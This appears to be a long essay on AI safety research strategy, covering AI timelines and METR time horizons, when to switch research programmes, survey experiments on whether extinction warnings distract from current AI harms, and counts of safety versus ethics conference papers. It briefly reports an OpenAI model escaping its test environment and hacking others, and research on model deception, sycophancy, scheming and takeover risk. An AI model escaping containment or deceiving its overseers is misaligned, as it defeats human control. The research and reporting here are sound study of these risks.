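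Short AI timelines make writing up research seem even less worthwhile. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. Many researchers post preprints or forum essays instead. A careful preprint preserves as much as a journal article, so skipping the journals probably does little harm to continuity. Not writing up the work at all does more harm, because whoever returns to the question later has to start again. Researchers at companies may also avoid long projects because they doubt they can publish them. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process involving policy, communications and legal staff, and said people who expected it to block a paper wondered why they should put the time in.

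Changing priorities can hurt doctoral students because a doctorate can last six years. Trainees can also crowd into a direction quickly, as they did in interpretability. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers who study language models, wrote about the rush in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Others in their field complained that the newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. Students whose direction loses its funding can still use some of their skills elsewhere. Someone who has learned to analyse the inner workings of language models can use much of that skill to build evaluations, while someone who has spent six years on the decision theory of idealised agents will probably find it harder to switch to other work.

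### The cost of staying put

The case for changing direction often starts with how fast AI itself changes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour on largely software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two, so even a two-year research programme would end with models very unlike the ones it began with.

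The trend in METR's time horizons looks solid, but their level is less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI does far worse on real research inside companies than on METR's tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. That is far below a 27-hour horizon, as Naam would expect, but it was twice the rate in March.

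Safety research can become outdated quickly, as the UK's AI Security Institute found. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test yet, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. If a team had promised a funder six years of measurements on that network, it would have been foolish to carry on with them.

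The survival calculation leaves out the time lost when researchers persist with a failed idea. A programme that continues for four years after its central idea has failed takes up time that could have gone to two two-year programmes. Researchers who have staked their reputations on an idea are also badly placed to notice that it has failed, so a field that rewards persistence will keep some bad programmes going. If dangerous systems might arrive soon, the field may not have time to make up for those four years.

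How quickly a research programme becomes outdated depends on its question, however. A test of whether models can break into a network stops being informative once they all can. But the question of how a person can supervise a system that knows more than they do becomes more pressing as models improve. A researcher who dropped it every time a new model came out would have misunderstood why it was hard. METR's trend is a good argument for replacing tests and experimental set-ups often, but a much weaker one for replacing the research questions.

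### New evidence or fashion

A team deciding whether to switch programmes should count only the work still ahead of it. Suppose it is two years into a six-year programme with a 30% chance of success, and another six-year programme would produce an equally valuable result. Finishing would take four more years and switching would take six, so switching makes sense only if the new programme has at least a 45% chance of success. If the new programme's chance is also 30%, the team should stay unless its current programme's chance falls below 20%.

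A switch therefore needs new evidence about one of the two directions. An experiment that should have worked in theory might fail, or another group might solve the problem first. If the only change is in how many other people do the work or which topics funders like, the switch is just following fashion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made roughly this accusation about mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. He called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them.

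Such an accusation is hard to check from outside, because grantmakers may have favored interpretability for its results. A student who follows them may also be acting sensibly, since a direction with no funding can't pay her stipend. But if most students choose this way, the number of students in a direction reflects what funders believed a few years ago and is little evidence of whether the direction is working. Transformer blames the field's small and tightly connected community for concentrating research in a few directions when it should be pursuing a wider range.

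An incident can also give researchers good reason to think that safety problems are urgent and to move into the field, but it seldom shows which line of safety research will solve those problems. At OpenAI, the recorded weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through hiring and partly because researchers left other work. The growth picked up after the company responded to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

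A change in AI timelines has no bearing on whether a research direction is sound, but it does affect whether the work can finish in time, so it can be a good reason to switch. But timeline estimates change often. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, that guess already seemed much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A new model had reached about 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people revised their timelines again in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its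 successors.

Both updates were in the same direction, and ignoring them would have been wrong. But a funder who reconsidered every six-year programme after each update would soon produce something like the 20% annual cut, for reasons unrelated to the programmes.

### Which timelines to plan for

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the common assumption that anyone who takes short timelines seriously should work as if they were true. The usual reasoning is that if timelines are short, fewer people will have had a chance to help and the danger will be greater. MacAskill and Taylor call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

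They separate the probability of a scenario from its leverage, the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario comes true. Planning sensibly means multiplying the two, but they estimate only leverage. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first. The world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on the most powerful AI. The AI safety community has plenty of money but can't spend most of it in time.
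- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, though China might. Governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI, and progress after automation is probably slower.
- **End of 2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had nearly twenty more years to learn and to raise money, but may have fewer good ways to spend it.

MacAskill and Taylor estimate the value of work on preventing an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Preventing a takeover achieves less if people would ruin the future anyway. Each of them estimated the chances of avoiding four other failures: a group of fewer than 20 people seizing almost all power, another global catastrophe, power going to people whose values aren't good enough, and a failure to reflect well or to bargain between different values.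 Multiplying these four chances gives a rough index of the future's value.

| AI research automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor at every date, but only the ratios matter for choosing between dates, and both rank 2035 highest. A very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one makes it more likely that authoritarian countries control more of the future. Taylor's figure for 2045 seems to contain an error, since the four probabilities behind it multiply to 0.16. Using 0.16 would make the future after a 2035 transition about 75% more valuable than after a 2045 one, instead of the note's 93%, but wouldn't change the order.

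On Taylor's figures, people should focus on 2027 if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that scenario than in 2035, and on MacAskill's by at least 54% more. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet these thresholds, because skilled people are scarcer than money in a short scenario. For funders, they favour dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry, and a slower transition might let funders pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers whom people can still control. Money also has time to grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and nine years at those rates would multiply its resources by between 2.4 and 7.5. They tentatively advise people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted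 coups, to plan for 2045, because the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher if AI arrives late.

The probability a researcher assigns to each scenario can still reverse any of this. If she thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one, the 2027 scenario deserves her attention only if she can reduce risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much there as in the 2035 scenario.

The numbers are rough. MacAskill and Taylor describe several of them as illegible guesses, and admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. Their more convincing point is that a funder and a researcher with identical timelines may have good reasons to plan for different dates. Funders largely decide how long programmes last, and those who followed the advice could keep a six-year programme going despite many alarming forecasts. But they might have trouble staffing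 it if the most experienced researchers also followed the advice and moved to work aimed at 2027.

### Handing unfinished work to AI researchers

The survival calculation assumed that an unfinished programme is worth nothing. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that this assumption fails if AI will soon do research itself. People could give an AI a half-built theory and ask it to continue. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to work on. So even people who expect short timelines have reason to clarify agendas that humans alone could not make practical for decades. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations.

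How much this helps the case for long programmes depends on what an unfinished one is worth. If an interrupted six-year programme keeps half of its value, then with a 20% chance of being cut each year, its expected value rises from 0.26 of a finished programme to 0.63. If it keeps a tenth, its expected value rises to 0.34. In the comments on Nesov's essay, Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, which is close to the second case. He added that handing over a mistaken theory might entrench it, and that people who love theoretical work have an obvious motive to believe Nesov.

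Other commenters disagreed about who would continue the research. Nikola Jurkovic thought that AI agents would pursue only directions that the leaders of AI companies respected, so theorists should concentrate on becoming credible. John Wentworth replied that researchers outside the companies could use the public models. Thane Ruthenis expected companies to hold back their best models once these became dangerous or valuable enough, in which case a 90-day lag could leave outsiders far behind. By late 2026 the companies had stronger models than the ones they sold, which weakens Wentworth's reply. Another objection was that an AI capable of finishing the research might not be trustworthy enough to do it.

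Two experiments from August 2026 help test the idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For up to 48 hours, each agent read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on one chip and saw its score. The best methods also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen and in larger models.

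The researchers also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the highest of about 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that a human suggestion doesn't steer AI researchers towards better results. But both groups had read the same published research, so the experiment didn't test whether human work helps at all. When the researchers removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, down from 29.4%, although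 that was a single run. The agents also stuck closely to whatever dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one approach. If future AI researchers behave the same way, they may never pick up an agenda that nobody has written down, which would support Nesov's argument.

The agents were trying to raise a score, which agent foundations research mostly doesn't have. The other experiment concerns work without a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements and rate them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the raters were confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. Other researchers would pick the higher-rated proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, with a margin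 of error of about 10 points, so it may have done little better than guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web. That is a reasonable objection to the absolute scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A funder who drops a programme after quickly reading two proposals may be choosing almost at random, even if she sincerely believes she is judging merit.

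AI is better at choosing experiments when someone has already chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best recruited expert on each task. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

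This suggests that a hand-off could partly work for agent foundations. Computers can check proofs, so AI can probably use a precisely stated conjecture that a theorist leaves behind. But current models are poor at judging whether we could learn anything about a real system from the resulting theorem. Theorists who accept Nesov's argument should therefore spend more of their time stating problems clearly and explaining why they matter, and less on proofs that AI may soon supply. They would also have to write all of this down, and some researchers feel too busy to publish.

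### Spreading work across timelines

A field can divide its researchers between projects that produce results soon and projects that need years, rather than planning around one date. Suppose it has 100 researchers, and the first 50 on either kind of work achieve 10 units of good while the next 50 achieve only 5, because the best ideas are taken first. Suppose also that short-term work is useful only if timelines are short, and long-term work only if they are long. If short timelines have a 60% chance, putting everyone on short-term work yields an expected 0.6 × 15 = 9 units. An even split yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 units.

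The even split beats both all-or-nothing plans as long as the chance of short timelines is between one-third and two-thirds. A forecast could therefore rise from 40% to 60% without giving anyone a reason to switch projects, whereas a field that always put everyone on the likelier scenario would have to abandon all its projects. Spreading the work reduces turnover as well as risk. It helps less if returns don't diminish, or if people become nearly certain of one scenario. Someone who accepts Mowshowitz's reading of the evidence from November may think we are close to that point.

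The common reply that work for long timelines can wait holds for a report that someone can write in a month, but not for work that takes years. The reasoning is that if AI takes off soon, only the short-term work will have mattered, and if it doesn't, there will be time to do the rest. But a six-year programme that begins in 2030 finishes in 2036, too late if AI takes off in 2035, and adding people can't always speed up the work, because some steps have to happen in sequence. MacAskill and Taylor give the examples of outreach to students, support for politicians who are still in junior posts, and building a safety research community in China. They also point out that short-term work trains people who can later move to other problems, so the two kinds of work are not complete substitutes.

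Individual researchers can't spread themselves in this way. Someone already working at an AI company is well placed to work on the problems of the next two years, and a seventeen-year-old is not, even if they agree on every forecast. The work has to be spread across the field, and in practice only funders can do that. A foundation could promise a theory group six years of money and agree to reconsider only if the group's own results were bad. Other people's forecasts would then not affect the group's funding, but if those forecasts turned out to be right, the foundation would have committed money that it urgently needed elsewhere.

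## Survey experiments on public concern

Researchers can test the distraction argument most directly on public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that headlines about AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one but did not consistently reduce their concern about its current harms.

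### How the Zurich experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a few opening lines. Another read five about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

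Outside an experiment, people who read about extinction may be more anxious than those who don't, or follow technology more closely, and either could affect how much they worry about bias. Random assignment gives the groups about the same mix of people before they read anything, so any later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the headlines.

Surveys without a comparison group can't isolate an effect in this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, asking before and after the talk how much priority AI existential risk deserved. The results can describe how that audience's answers changed, but the attendees chose to be there, and some may have adjusted their answers to suit the occasion.

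Suppose the control group rates immediate harms at 7.0 out of 10. The distraction argument predicts that the extinction group will rate them lower, say 6.5, and will rate existential risks higher than the control group does. The higher rating is needed to check that the headlines made people think more about catastrophe. If they didn't, an unchanged rating for immediate harms would not be evidence against the argument.

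Hoes and Gilardi changed their questions across the three experiments because they came to doubt the original one. In February, they asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, which mixes up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May, they instead asked separately how likely a harm was over the next ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred. In June, they asked all three questions to see whether the earlier results would hold.

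| Date in 2024 | Participants | Questions | Statements each person rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability | One per type of outcome |
| 21 May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, impact | One per type of outcome |
| 13 June | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood, impact | All |

Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, an online panel, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

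### What they found

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant even if none of the hypotheses were true. The adjusted P values correct for the number of tests.

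| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
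| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Every estimate for immediate harms is positive, on both capability and likelihood. If anything, reading about extinction made people think AI was more likely to cause immediate harm too, rather than distracting them from it, but only the February result remains statistically significant after the correction.

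The results on impact support the paper's title less clearly. Of the three questions, impact is probably the closest to critics' concern, because someone who reads about extinction may still think biased hiring software is very likely but decide that it hardly matters. In May, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points. This was the largest effect on any of the ten-point scales, but it narrowly missed significance after correction. There was no such drop in June.

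Calculated from the P values, the 95% interval for the June effect on impact runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, and the May interval lies somewhere within −0.7 to −0.1. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, more than chance usually produces. Half of the May participants were British, and each person rated a single statement about immediate harms, so the May result may depend on the country or the wording. It may also be a fluke, since an odd result or two is to be expected in dozens of tests. The June experiment was larger and asked for more ratings from each person, which is a reason to trust it more. Its result is consistent with a small distraction effect on Americans but not a large one.

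Hoes and Gilardi also stress that people rated immediate harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, and about level with them on impact. This comparison is only weak evidence on whether extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, because the headlines could lower the rating of immediate harms and still leave it higher. For example, if they had cut it from 9 to 7, it would still have been above a rating of 6 for existential risks.

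The two researchers don't seem to have wanted to reassure people who worry about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the result, criticises Hoes for contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom" when announcing it. Any bias probably favoured finding a distraction effect. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

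### What a few headlines can't show

By February 2024, all four groups, including the control group, had lived through almost a year of prominent warnings about extinction. If those warnings had already made the public care less about discrimination, every group would have started from that lower level, and five more headlines might have added little. The experiments measure the effect of extra exposure, which could be much smaller than the effect of the original alarm. They also don't show whether small effects build up over months of reading or fade by the next day.

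The control group is also a poor baseline for one version of the complaint. Critics often imagine that an article about extinction replaces an article about bias, so the relevant comparison is between the extinction group and the group that read about immediate harms. Suppose stories about bias raise concern about bias by half a point and stories about extinction leave it unchanged. Extinction stories would look harmless compared with reading nothing, but each one that replaced a bias story would leave concern about bias half a point lower.

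An unchanged rating can also hide a change in salience. Someone might rate bias 7 both before and after reading the headlines but raise extinction from 4 to 8, so that bias is no longer the AI problem she would write to her representative about. In February and May, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes by impact and recorded whether they signed a petition, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. They have posted the data, so other researchers can check whether the rankings agree with the ratings. The experiments didn't measure donations, votes or budgets. They also predate the surge of public alarm about AI in September 2026, and extinction may draw more concern away from other AI problems once many people consider it a real possibility.

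### Making people choose between messages

Campaigners have run experiments that do force a choice. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, each person picked the most and least compelling message in each of 15 random sets of four. A theme's score is positive if people picked its messages as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

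Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children also scored well ahead of the rest, and weapons did modestly well. The other three had negative scores, with existential risk lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth. Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could lower the score of a whole theme. Mental health would have scored about zero without a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. The focus groups complicate the result for jobs, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw losing one as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

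Trippenbach and colleagues campaign on AI risk and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They would presumably have liked the extinction messages to work, which makes the low score more believable. But they also want to persuade fellow campaigners to change strategy, and they chose the wording of all 18 messages. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and can't relate extinction to their own lives. This explanation comes from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

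This kind of forced choice can't reveal crowding out either, because whenever one message wins, another has to lose, whatever effect the messages have on total concern. The test shows that messages about extinction do poorly when people see them beside messages about jobs and children, but not whether reading about extinction makes people less willing to sign a petition about jobs.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, found an even wider gap in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, messages about environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, relationship harms 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some behaviour as well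 as intentions. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Job losses did less well than in the American test, perhaps because that test had no environmental messages. Social Change Lab has a stake in the results, since its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

A campaigner can put both kinds of risk in one message, so the two don't have to compete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The story that worked with all of them began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. The groups were small and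 there was no comparison group, but the order of the story is consistent with the low scores extinction received when presented alone.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a similar progression in policy. They argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to independent audits, liability rules and testing before release, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. Near-term campaigns would then complement existential-risk work. They concede that such campaigns might instead stall at something like age limits for chatbots, and we can't tell from a message test which outcome is more likely.

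A better test of crowding out would combine the Zurich headlines with a fixed budget. Suppose each participant has $100 to give away or keep, and the control group gives an average of $60 to near-term work and $10 to existential-risk work. If people who read about extinction give $25 to existential-risk work and still give $60 to near-term work, the extra $15 is money they would otherwise have kept. If their near-term giving falls to $45, the extra $15 comes entirely from near-term work.

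### The finite pool of worry

The "finite pool of worry" is the theory that people can handle only so many threats at once, so one fear displaces another. Elke Weber of Princeton University coined the phrase in 2006, according to *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*. Grist's *Google searches for global warming go down* (2010) describes some of the early evidence. When unemployment rose in a Californian county, fewer of its residents named the environment as the most important policy issue. But only one issue can be the most important, so the environment could lose that place even if nobody worried about it less.

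The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers separate worry from attention, because it introduced an enormous new threat unrelated to people's earlier views on the climate. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. Weber, who coined the phrase, co-wrote the paper, which found limited support for the idea. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Concern about the climate had barely declined, and participants thought climate change was a bigger threat than the virus. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites work in which climate worry fell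 during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

The Zurich result is roughly what one would expect from this research, since Hoes and Gilardi asked people to assess risks and did not track what they later read or discussed. Attention seems to be more limited than concern, but even so, more attention to one issue reduces attention to only some others. In the pandemic study, people who gave more attention to COVID-19 gave less to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic had obviously affected.

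Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, found the same pattern in 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky. After the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, users' attention to it and to Israel and Palestine tended to rise together, while other political subjects and non-political ones lost share. Nearly half of the users whose conflict reposts had been mainly about Russia and Ukraine switched to the new conflict, though many drifted back over the summer. Some of that switching may not reflect a loss of interest in Ukraine, because Kalashi and colleagues classified users by each war's share of their conflict reposts. A user who reposted as much about Ukraine as before, and far more about Iran, would count as having switched.

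Whether extinction draws attention away from bias may therefore depend on whether people see them as parts of one subject. Clearer Thinking surveyed people about 16 concerns over AI and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Someone worried about job losses was usually worried about plagiarism too. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, but the two factors can still be correlated. Differences between people are weak evidence about how one person divides their attention, since an anxious person may worry about everything and still have limited time for the news. But if most people see bias and extinction as parts of the same problem, alarm about one should draw some attention to the other, and the subjects that lose attention are more likely to be ones that have little to do with AI, such as climate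 change.

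## Counts of published papers and of co-authors

Researchers have limited time, so if existential-risk work draws them away from near-term harms, the publication record ought to show it. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety and ethics papers among the 69,290 that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025. But the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled too, and very little of the new safety research was about catastrophe.

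### Sorting the papers

Four of the ten conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover ethics. Silva and Oduro call the first seven "mainstream". They had a language model read each title and abstract and choose one of four classes:

- **ethics:** harms to people and groups, including loss of privacy;
- **safety:** aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe;
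- **reliability:** robustness and explanation for narrower systems;
- **everything else.**

They chose this narrow definition of safety because it matches the risks that trigger action under most AI companies' safety frameworks. In a second pass, a model removed papers that mentioned the concern only in passing, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

Language models can misread abstracts, so Silva and Oduro ran samples through a second model from another developer. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on which papers raised the concern only in passing, with a kappa of 0.46. One of the researchers then judged 131 cases in which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96. The exact counts are therefore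 uncertain, but the trend looks reliable because the totals after the first and second passes follow the same curve.

The definitions probably matter more than the labelling errors. An attack that fools an image classifier counts as reliability research, while an attack on a chatbot counts as safety. A team that did the first in 2020 and the second in 2025 would add a paper to the safety total without changing its interests much. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety in their study of conference papers. When Silva and Oduro compared the two datasets, only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety were also classed as safety in their own data. Most of the others were under reliability or "everything else". For ethics papers, the match was 81%. Under the broader definition, growth in safety would almost certainly be well below 38-fold, because researchers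 were already publishing many papers on robustness in 2020.

### Did safety grow at the expense of ethics?

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38-fold |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8-fold |
| Everything else | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) | 2.7-fold |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |

From 2020 to 2025, the number of ethics papers grew faster than the conferences did. Ethics stayed between roughly 5% and 7% of all papers, and its share was higher at the end than at the beginning. Its share of safety and ethics papers combined fell from 90% to 49%, which could be read as crowding out, but over the whole period the share of papers that safety gained came from the rest of AI research.

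Ethics looks weaker at the mainstream conferences, where its share of papers rose and then partly fell back. Silva and Oduro report that ethics fell to 4.2% of papers there in 2025, while safety reached 6.4%. The ethics share was still higher than in 2020, when it was probably about 3%. It was at least 2.6% that year, because the ethics conferences published only 138 papers, so at least 180 of the 318 ethics papers must have appeared at mainstream conferences. From the percentages that Silva and Oduro give for each half of the period, one can estimate that ethics averaged about 3% of mainstream papers from 2020 to 2022 and about 5% in 2023 and 2024.

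Mainstream conferences accepted 836 ethics papers in 2025, up from roughly 600 a year in 2023 and 2024, even though ethics' share of papers fell. If ethics had kept its 5% share, they would have accepted about 985, or around 150 more. Safety gained about 700 papers across all ten conferences that year, so even if every missing ethics paper had become a safety paper, that would explain only about a fifth of safety's growth.

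This estimate assumes that ethics would otherwise have kept its share, which nobody can check. Ethics might have grown much faster after ChatGPT if safety had not been so attractive to students and funders, or the dip might have had nothing to do with safety. Silva and Oduro mention political attacks on research associated with diversity and inclusion, which could also discourage people from studying discrimination. The counts rule out the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which ethics research shrinks as safety research grows, but safety may still have slowed the growth of ethics research.

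"Ethics" is also broader here than in most versions of the complaint. Privacy accounts for 23% of the ethics papers, and for almost half at two of the largest machine learning conferences. Much of the privacy work is technical research on training models without exposing personal data. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers, growing from roughly 130 papers in 2020 to nearly 500 in 2025, so the growth in ethics papers did not come from privacy alone.

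### Safety papers are seldom about catastrophe

The distraction argument concerns existential risk, and most safety papers aren't directly about it. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to one of 19 topics. Three of these, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training, account for 72% of all safety papers. The topics closest to catastrophe hardly appear:

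| Topic | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control of models that may be working against their users | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |
| Total | 28 of 2,182 (1.3%) |

Silva and Oduro count only these 28 papers as the field's research on catastrophic risk, which is a little too strict. Many people study scalable oversight or agent foundations because they fear losing control of a superintelligence. Adding those two topics and the three papers on models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave brings the total to 181, or 8%. Some interpretability researchers have the same motive, but they seldom say so in their abstracts. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where researchers who don't submit to conferences publish much of this work.

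Still, most of the growth from 34 papers to 1,282 was in work other than existential-risk research. A paper on stopping a chatbot from giving abusive answers, for example, is about a harm that exists now. About 22% of red-teaming papers and 17% of alignment-training papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 2% of interpretability papers. If safety did take researchers from ethics, most of them probably went to work on the behaviour of current language models. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which grouped AI papers by meaning, also found that safety and robustness grew faster than any other topics between 2020 and 2025, but it too counted existential-risk and near-term work together.

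### Research on race

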